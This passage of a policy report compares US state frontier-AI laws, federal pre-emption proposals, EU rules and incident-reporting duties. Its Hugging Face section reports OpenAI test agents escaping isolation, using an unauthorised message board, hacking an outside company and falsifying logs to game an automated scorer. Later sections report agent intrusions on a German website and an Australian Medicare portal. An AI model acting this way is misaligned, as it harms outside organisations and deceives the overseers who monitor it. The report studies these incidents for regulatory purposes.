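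Frameworks are a harder case. If a federal law required a framework on somewhat different terms, a developer could publish only the federal version under the broad reading, and probably under the narrower one too, because the federal duty would be a counterpart to the state one. The two readings would give different results if the federal law had no framework duty, but the agency should not have designated such a law.

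No court has ruled on the point yet. Only the Attorney General can bring penalty cases, so that office's view will matter most at first. The agency could remove much of the doubt by listing the Illinois duties that each designation covers.

### If Congress passed only the Moran bill

No state appears to have designated a federal standard. California's clause has been in effect since January 2026, but the New York and Illinois clauses do not take effect until 1 January 2027. More importantly, no federal law requires developers to report critical safety incidents. The closest candidate is the pending cyber-reporting duty under CIRCIA. It would cover some thefts of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), but Congress wrote it for cyberattacks.

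A more useful test is to suppose that Congress passed only a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, because that bill covers little besides incident reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), drafted in June, would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of when they knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred. The bill has no framework duty, audit requirement or clause pre-empting state law.

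| Test | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting at least substantially equivalent | Probably met | Not met at seven days, but Commerce could set a shorter deadline | Same as New York |
| Aimed at catastrophic risk | Probably met | Probably met | Doubtful, because there is no framework duty |
| Independent audits | No such test | No such test | Not met |
| Result | The state could designate it | The state could designate it if Commerce shortened the deadline | The state could not designate it |

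California has the easiest decision because the federal deadline is stricter than its own 15 days. The federal list of reportable events is also wide, and includes dangerous capabilities and near misses where only luck prevented harm. It does not expressly mention harm that has already happened, which the state laws cover. But in most disasters the model's behaviour or capabilities would presumably be reportable anyway, and Commerce could add events by regulation.

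Even so, California would be wise to wait for those regulations. The bill requires faster reports of imminent dangers but lets Commerce set the deadline, while California requires a warning within 24 hours. Commerce would also have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers. Developers outside that group would have no federal duty and would have to keep reporting to California.

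New York requires reports within 72 hours, and its officials could hardly call a seven-day federal deadline substantially equivalent. But the bill makes seven days the maximum and lets Commerce require the first report sooner. If Commerce chose 72 hours, New York could designate the federal regulation, and developers would then not need to follow the state's separate rule.

The Illinois agency could not designate the federal bill, however short its reporting deadline, because the bill requires no audits. A developer would have to report to Commerce under federal law and to the Illinois agency and Attorney General under state law, even though the federal report would contain all the information Illinois requires. Under the first Senate amendment, Illinois could have recognised the federal rule on much the same terms as New York.

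The bill's limits on the use of reports would cause problems in the two states that could recognise it. Federal, state and local governments could not use information submitted under the law to regulate a developer or bring an enforcement action against it. No one could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. A government could still hold the developer liable for the incident using evidence the government obtained independently.

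California would then have recognised a report that it might never receive and could not use in court. The bill lets Commerce share reports with other agencies, but the definition of "agency" it borrows covers only federal bodies. New York would at least receive its copy, and its officials could warn hospitals or the police, since the ban covers only action against the developer.

It is less clear whether either state could punish a late or incomplete report. The report may be the best evidence that the developer broke the federal rule, and the bill allows the use of a report to enforce "the requirements of this section". A state could argue that it was enforcing those requirements, but the developer would answer that the state was enforcing its own statute. If the developer had filed nothing, the state would need evidence from another source, such as a whistleblower.

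These restrictions have a reasonable purpose, because regulators of early AI incidents need candid accounts, and a company that expects its report to appear in a lawsuit will have lawyers remove anything useful from it. Commerce could still fine a developer up to $2 million for each violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. But state officials would have to decide whether a reporting rule that takes evidence away from them is equivalent to their own. Under the clauses, they would compare "standards or requirements" for reporting, which suggests that they should look mainly at what developers report and when. On that reading, California and New York could find the rule equivalent but still decline to recognise it, because designation is optional.

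### Proposals to accept the EU code or another state's framework

In August 2025, while California's bill was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking the state to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law that Newsom signed the next month is much narrower. It recognises only federal rules, and only for incident reporting.

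Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, contained similar ideas but, despite its name, was separate from SB 315 and worked differently. It offered developers protection from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. The developer also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

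A developer that had produced a substantially similar protocol could also satisfy these conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for the code of practice. Alternatively, it could make an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. A separate provision covered developers that complied with another state's substantially similar framework.

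Illinois's SB 3444 would have accepted outside rules for safety frameworks, while the clauses enacted in California and New York accept them only for incident reports. The bill would have required developers to explain in their protocols how they would monitor for critical harm and respond to it, but not to report incidents to the state.

There is a fair argument for accepting the EU code, since a developer that sells in Europe already meets it. SB 3444 called only for "a high-level summary" of testing, thresholds and safeguards, so a serious European commitment might well have been more demanding than the Illinois protocol. Recognition would have spared the developer a second set of documents without obviously lowering its standards.

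The bill's test was weak, however, because a developer qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU requirements, whether or not it had complied with them. The bill's provision on other states' frameworks was better, since it required the developer to be in compliance. California's clause also depends on compliance, protecting a developer only to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

A mistake would also have had larger consequences than wrongly accepting a foreign reporting rule, which may leave a regulator with poor reports. If Illinois had wrongly accepted a developer's promise under the EU code, people injured in a disaster could have lost their right to compensation. Illinois would have depended on European officials to enforce that promise, and Verdier's doubts about foreign supervision would have applied in full.

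SB 3444 would also have stopped applying as soon as the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, even if those requirements were weaker than its own. The effect would have resembled pre-emption, except that Illinois would have chosen it in advance. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which recognises neither the EU code nor another state's framework.

### Pre-emption in the FRONTIER Act

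The main alternative to recognition is a federal law that replaces the state duties. On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework, undergo an annual audit and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The largest developers would also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

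Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses and consumers use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. They could also enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

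Because of the word "new", section 9 could be read as blocking only obligations that states create after the federal law passes. The sponsors evidently mean it to cover existing state laws too, since the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. If a court agreed with that broader reading, the deemed-compliance clauses would be redundant.

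The FRONTIER Act is also the federal proposal most likely to satisfy Illinois's cumulative test, because it covers incident reporting, frameworks and audits in language that often matches the state law. Illinois might well have to designate the Act if it did not contain section 9, which would make the Illinois conditions irrelevant.

A state that recognises a federal rule excuses only developers that meet it, whereas the pre-emption in section 9 applies to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including companies with no corresponding federal duty. The federal framework duty would apply to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Illinois applies its framework duty to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, whatever they spend on AI. A company with $600 million in revenue that trained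 a frontier model but spent only $800 million on AI over three years would therefore owe a framework in Illinois but not under the federal law, and would owe none at all if section 9 displaced the Illinois duty.

State framework duties could also end months before the federal ones began. Section 9 has no delayed starting date, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. Congress could fix both problems by displacing a state duty only for developers already subject to the federal equivalent.

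States would keep some role under the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption, but they would lose the power to decide what developers must do. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In these respects a state might do better under the FRONTIER Act than by recognising the Moran bill, which gives it neither the reports nor a clear right to enforce.

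The sponsors argue that developers need one set of rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, contrasts its uniform standards with a fifty-state patchwork. The Moran example gives this argument some support, since three states with closely related laws could reach three different results about the same federal rule. Pritzker instead faults Congress and the president. At the signing of SB 315, he said they ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to do so, according to the Daily Herald.

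The sponsors have already narrowed their proposal once. In June they circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft's limit on state laws as temporary, whereas section 9 has no end date. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would turn leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards. Reports differed on whether the draft would override the state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not, but also quoted Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

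LawAI, a legal research institute, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought Congress should narrow its pre-emption and somewhat strengthen its federal powers before passing it. The July bill limited pre-emption to catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says this addressed the main concern of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill.

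The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, to the remaining pre-emption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. State law might partly fill the whistleblower gap. Section 9 covers disclosures and reports *by a developer*, so Illinois's protection for employees who report dangers would arguably survive.

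Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Moran bill had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, three from each party, and records its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Congress had moved slowly on AI in general. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

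## Whether one incident report could satisfy several AI laws

One incident report could satisfy two laws only if both cover the same event and the report reaches both authorities in time. The New York and Illinois laws have nearly identical coverage and deadlines. California allows developers much more time, and the EU AI Act covers different kinds of harm. All three states' laws leave out most incidents in which nobody is hurt. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, and California officials concluded that their state's law did not require a report.

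### How the reporting duties differ

Of the five sets of duties compared below, only California's and the EU's are in force. Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the EU duty, which applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines and follow-up reports.

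| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Catastrophic harm; stolen weights or loss of control, if someone is hurt; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Same list, but stolen weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | Death, or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; under the code, also cybersecurity breaches |
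| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; under the code, two to 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
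| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same | Same | Similar, plus anything Commerce requires by regulation | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Same | Same | Only officials with a specific need to know | Sharing outside the EU depends on confidentiality agreements |
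| Follow-up | Developer may amend its report | Same | Same | Developer may amend its report | Under the code, regular updates and a final report |

The three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A developer must report:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
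2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's deception of its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act keeps this list but drops the words about death and injury. Suppose a foreign spy agency copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt. The developer would owe no report to California, New York or Illinois for the theft itself. The federal bill would require it to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, while officials might still be able to limit the damage.

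Only deception can trigger a state report before any harm occurs, and this trigger is easy to overlook. The California State Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the state's reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but did not mention deception.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's statute (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026) gives 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief, but does not specify which applies if a company forms the belief a week before it makes the determination.

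The EU's definition of a serious incident covers much smaller harms. According to DLA Piper (2025), it includes incidents that directly or indirectly lead to one person's death or serious harm to a person's health. If a model gave someone fatal medical advice, its provider might have to report the death in the EU. The three states would require a report only if the death also involved stolen weights, a loss of control or a catastrophe.

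Conversely, the EU has no obvious category for a model that deceives its developer without harming anyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that unintended behaviour with no concrete consequence has no clear reporting deadline.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its requirement to report "without undue delay" and mentions a reporting template published by the European Commission. The code gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A state report, by contrast, could be a single page with no later updates.

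### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and it had relaxed some of the safeguards it uses on released products. OpenAI meant to keep the AI agents isolated from each other and from the internet. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and some private data.

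METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

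OpenAI learned of the problem in stages. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people in charge did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began a few days later. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the company linked the breach to its agents. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

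The table counts each deadline from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection. It treats the New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act as if they had been in force.

| Law | Did it require a report? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | State officials said no; arguable | 4 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York (hypothetical) | Arguable, as in California | 23 July | Department of Financial Services |
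| Illinois (hypothetical) | Arguable, as in California | 23 July | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act (hypothetical) | Probably, as a loss of control | 23 July | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| EU | Probably, though lawyers disagree | 25 July, under the code | AI Office |

OpenAI went public before any of these dates, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. What mattered was whether the incident qualified.

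Nobody is known to have been hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the incident could meet the state definition only as deception. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to complete their task. They found it easier to argue that the incident fell outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, because OpenAI had been testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were least sure that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

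The evidence of deception became stronger in August. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they believed an automated scorer would read those records. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which supports the view that it revealed a serious risk. But a state would still have to show that the risk reached the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. California's conclusion is defensible, but less clearly than it was in July.

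The FRONTIER Act would have avoided most of this argument. It does not define "loss of control", but agents that escape isolation and attack another company for several days would fit most ordinary meanings of the term. It is harder to say when OpenAI would have had to report. If an agent's unauthorised internet access in May counted as a loss of control, the 72-hour deadline would have passed more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that nobody had yet put the facts together. A regulator might reply that one team's failure to tell another does not excuse the company from the deadline.

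Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the internal research model that was chiefly responsible. The act also exempts research, testing and development before release, according to MLex (2026). That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how the act treats a model that escapes from a closed test.

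Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released, also took part, which supports that view. OpenAI says its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. The case for an EU duty to report would be much weaker if only unreleased models had been involved.

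### What California and the EU learned, and what they did

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. In a later statement quoted by Mission Local, the office said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The office's first annual summary of incidents, due on 1 January 2027, may help show whether companies are complying.

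California therefore relied on what OpenAI chose to publish. The company was fairly open, but METR's investigators agreed not to examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A mandatory report might not have added much. Arnold and Llerena list questions that officials would want answered, including how hard it was to escape the isolation, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen earlier warnings. The state form includes none of these questions.

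California could still act without a report. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen its AI law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

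The EU learned of the incident more directly. Herbosch reports that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The office gained its enforcement powers in August. By mid-October it had sent formal questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. On 4 December Reuters, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

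Even within the EU, similar incidents have led to different reports. In May many OpenAI agents took over a German website. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web found that nobody had said which legal duty the report was meant to satisfy.

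OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems after the software-sharing service. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, but that the act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Another government would find it hard to rely on EU reports until the Commission settles this.

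### The Medicare breach and the country where harm occurs

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

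OpenAI gave Australian officials no warning for at least two months. The effects turned out to be small, but unless officials had noticed the intrusion themselves, they could not use that time to check what the agent had seen, look for the same weakness in other government systems or decide whether patients needed to know.

Suppose Australia had its own AI reporting law and accepted compliance with California's instead. OpenAI would probably have owed no report to either government, because nobody was injured. Even if it had reported to California, Australia might not have learned of the incident. The state's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets officials pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

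A country that recognises another's reporting rule therefore needs a separate safeguard for harm on its territory. The developer should have to notify the country where the affected system is, even if the developer's own regulator does not require a report. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects many governments to want reports when AI models cause serious harm within their borders.

The affected organisation also needs a warning. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. No reporting deadline could have helped then, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done.

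### Which reports could replace each other

An authority can safely accept a report made under another law if that law covers at least the same events and requires the report at least as soon. Recognition may therefore work in only one direction. The state clauses recognise only federal rules, so most of the combinations in the table below would need new legislation. The table compares only the reporting duties, not whether current law allows recognition.

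| Report made under | California could accept it | New York could accept it | Illinois could accept it | Commerce could accept it | EU could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California law | – | No: too slow | No: too slow | No: too slow, too few events | No: too few events |
| New York law | Yes | – | Yes | No: too few events | No: too few events |
| Illinois law | Yes | Yes | – | No: too few events | No: too few events |
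| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | For some events |
| EU law and code | For some events | No: usually too slow | No: usually too slow | No: usually too slow, too few events | – |

New York and Illinois are the best match. Their definitions are the same, and both allow 72 hours for reporting and require the same few facts. Either state could accept the other's report if the developer sent it a copy, although New York would first have to clarify when its 72 hours begin.

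California could accept reports filed under New York or Illinois law, since a report that meets a 72-hour deadline also meets a 15-day one. New York and Illinois could not accept California's reports in the same way, because a developer could wait two weeks and still comply with California law. If California shortened its deadline to 72 hours, all three states could recognise each other's reports.

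All three could also accept a report under the FRONTIER Act, which covers more events than they do and sets deadlines at least as short as theirs. The bill's pre-emption clause would probably remove the state duties anyway. Commerce could rely on state reports only if the states dropped their injury conditions.

Recognition between the EU and the United States would have to be narrower. California could accept an EU report about a serious injury caused by a released model that had escaped control, because the code's longest deadline matches California's 15 days. It could not assume that the EU would receive reports about a deceptive model that had harmed nobody, or about an unreleased model. The EU could accept a federal report of a loss of control, but could not assume that companies would report every death or violation of fundamental rights under the FRONTIER Act.

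The two sides could recognise each other's reports only for events that both laws cover, and keep their own duties for the rest. That would be partial recognition within a single category of duty. It would save developers less work than full recognition, because they would still have to check each incident against both definitions, but neither side would have to give up information it now receives.

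### A common form, the shortest deadline and copies

Most of these gaps would close if developers filed one form with every authority concerned, by the shortest applicable deadline. A developer can already do much of this voluntarily, because the state forms are so short that a company that has written one can file all three in little time. Recognition would save more effort if the laws defined a reportable incident the same way, because deciding whether an incident qualifies is harder than describing it.

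The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a basis for the form. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission's guidance on a separate reporting duty, for high-risk AI systems, is meant to align with international work such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. If American states built their forms around the same criteria, officials could at least compare reports from different places.

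A common form would settle what a report contains, but not which incidents developers must report, when or to whom. Developers could meet most of the deadlines compared here by sending a brief first notice within 72 hours and a fuller report later. That would be too late for the code's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure and for the American laws' 24-hour warnings to police and other responders, which should stay under local rules in any case.

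Arnold and Llerena likewise suggest a simple notice first and a detailed report after the developer has dealt with the incident. They would also widen the state triggers to cover theft of a model and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, and let regulators adjust the list as they learn more. These changes would bring the state laws close to the FRONTIER Act. They would also produce more reports of minor events, but a short notice takes a developer little effort.

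Providing copies is the most important of the three changes, and it is simplest for the developer to send them directly, as British dealers do for the SEC. Sharing between governments is harder under the present laws. New York can pass reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states and perhaps foreign governments. The Illinois text is as narrow as California's on this point.

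Developers also need to know that each copy will stay confidential. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law if a developer submits them under the state's reporting section. If OpenAI had voluntarily sent California a copy of its EU report on Hugging Face, the exemption might not have applied, because state officials did not consider the event a critical safety incident. Any clause recognising foreign reports should extend the same protection to copies of those reports.

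Arnold and Llerena also propose that the United States and its close allies share selected information about AI security incidents. Article 78(5) of the AI Act already allows such sharing if the Commission and EU member states have confidentiality agreements with the other country. These agreements would let American officials see a report filed in Brussels, but a developer would still have to file in both places until the United States agreed to accept the EU report in place of its own.

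## Whether safety frameworks can stay under local rules

The three state laws specify which subjects a safety framework must cover but leave most of the policies to the developer. One document can therefore satisfy all three laws, and with some additions EU requirements too, without any authority recognising another's rules. This makes it easier to limit recognition to incident reports and leave frameworks under local law. But the framework and reporting duties overlap, because a framework must cover how the developer handles incidents, and regulators need incident reports to judge whether the framework works.

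### What the framework duties require

California and New York require large frontier developers to cover the same ten subjects in their safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists them, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the steps the developer takes to reduce that risk, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. The eighth is identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. The law does not set a threshold itself or name a safeguard that every developer must use.

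New York and California word this duty slightly differently. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two duties as identical, but a framework written in general terms might satisfy California's law and not New York's. New York's new oversight office can also add publication requirements by regulation.

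Illinois adopted the same ten subjects, but its framework duty does not begin until 1 January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. From then on, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York imposes a similar duty. Under the Illinois General Assembly's signed text, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the results. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls and reports any material deviations from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

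The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. It does not assess the framework's quality, so a developer could pass by following a weak one.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more demanding. A signatory's framework must be "state-of-the-art", set tiers of risk, explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The code also covers large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, which the states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. It can also apply to smaller models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code with a statement from its drafters, gives the EU's threshold as 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of the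 states' figure.

| | California and New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Ten subjects | Same ten, from 2028 | Risk assessment and safeguards, plus risk tiers, forecasts and who is responsible |
| Publication | The framework, on the developer's website | Same | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What officials receive | The public version | The public version and a redacted audit report | The unredacted framework, within five business days of its approval |
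| Review | At least once a year | Same | Every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss casts doubt on the framework |
| Changes | Published with reasons within 30 days, if material | Same | Recorded in a changelog and shown to the AI Office |
| Redactions | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons | Same, but the auditor sees the original | The public summary can omit sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
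| False statements about risk or compliance | Prohibited | Prohibited | No equivalent rule |
| Breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York, up to $3 million after the first | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The signatory must assess any lapses and plan remedies if they could recur |
| Annual compliance audit | No | Yes | No, but outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |

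The EU's AI Office sees the whole framework, while the public may see only a summary or nothing at all. In the states, everyone can read the published framework, but officials see no more than the public unless they obtain the original. California requires developers to describe and justify each redaction, as far as they safely can, and to keep the redacted text for five years.

The states' penalties make a developer's voluntary promises legally enforceable. If a developer promises in its framework to have outside testing before every release and then skips a test, the attorney general can sue, even though no statute required the test. The ban on false statements also covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models, including in a press release. California excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

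### How developers publish their frameworks

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a single document that serves as both its framework under California law and the public summary that the EU code calls for. It covers all four risks the code specifies, including manipulation, although OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code.

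The two sets of promises in OpenAI's document differ slightly. OpenAI promises to update its report on a model after a serious incident that undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. It also promises to draw up a remediation plan when it finds that it has not followed the framework, but only under the EU code. California could enforce most of the document but would struggle to enforce these parts.

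Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. The company said it would use the document for that law "and other regulatory requirements". In a later statement carried by MarketNews, it also named New York's law and the EU code among the requirements it addresses through this and other public documents.

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep their voluntary commitments in a policy separate from their legal framework, instead of writing a framework for each government. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar role. A state can penalise a developer that breaks its legal framework, but probably not one that breaks only its voluntary policy, unless the developer also made a misleading statement about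 that policy.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its safety framework on 17 April 2026. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the framework's stronger security standard but found the new governance section thin and said the framework still relied on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. A duty to publish cannot fix that weakness, though an audit might at least show whether the company follows its own procedures.

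Smaller developers could start from a template that METR (2025) based mainly on the EU code, the most detailed of these regimes. METR warned that the template might not fully meet the code's requirements.

Lawyers disagree about how much the state laws have in common. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws. Crowell & Moring's description fits the contents of a safety framework well, but "patchwork" better describes the audit and the different reporting deadlines.

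### The case for separating the two duties

Duplicate incident reporting does the most harm because a developer may still be trying to contain the incident when it has to write the reports, and the people who understand what happened are the ones it can least spare. By contrast, it can plan a safety framework months ahead.

The argument from urgency is sound, but recognition would save little work on the state reports, which require only a few facts. It would save more on EU reports, because the final version must analyse the root cause, including any failures of the developer's safeguards. Those reports are also the hardest to match, because EU and American laws cover such different events that recognition between them could apply only to some incidents.

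Safety frameworks, by contrast, have little need for recognition because a developer can use one document in several jurisdictions, as OpenAI does. One drawback is that each government can hold the developer to what the shared document says, so the developer may include only the minimum. OpenAI describes its framework as meeting "baseline legal requirements". Recognition would not remove that incentive, since a developer with only one regulator could also be held to what it publishes.

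Audits may become an exception. Only Illinois requires one now, so no audits overlap yet. If California and New York added their own, a developer could face three sets of auditors checking its compliance with nearly identical duties. The states could then accept one auditor's findings, much as the FDA accepts a European inspector's report, and still decide for themselves whether to penalise the developer.

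Local framework rules also keep a developer's promises enforceable where its customers live. If California accepted compliance with the EU code in place of its own framework duty, it might have to rely on the AI Office to notice and punish a broken promise. But recognition need not end local enforcement. California's incident-reporting clause makes a breach of the federal rule a state violation, and the legislature could treat the EU code the same way.

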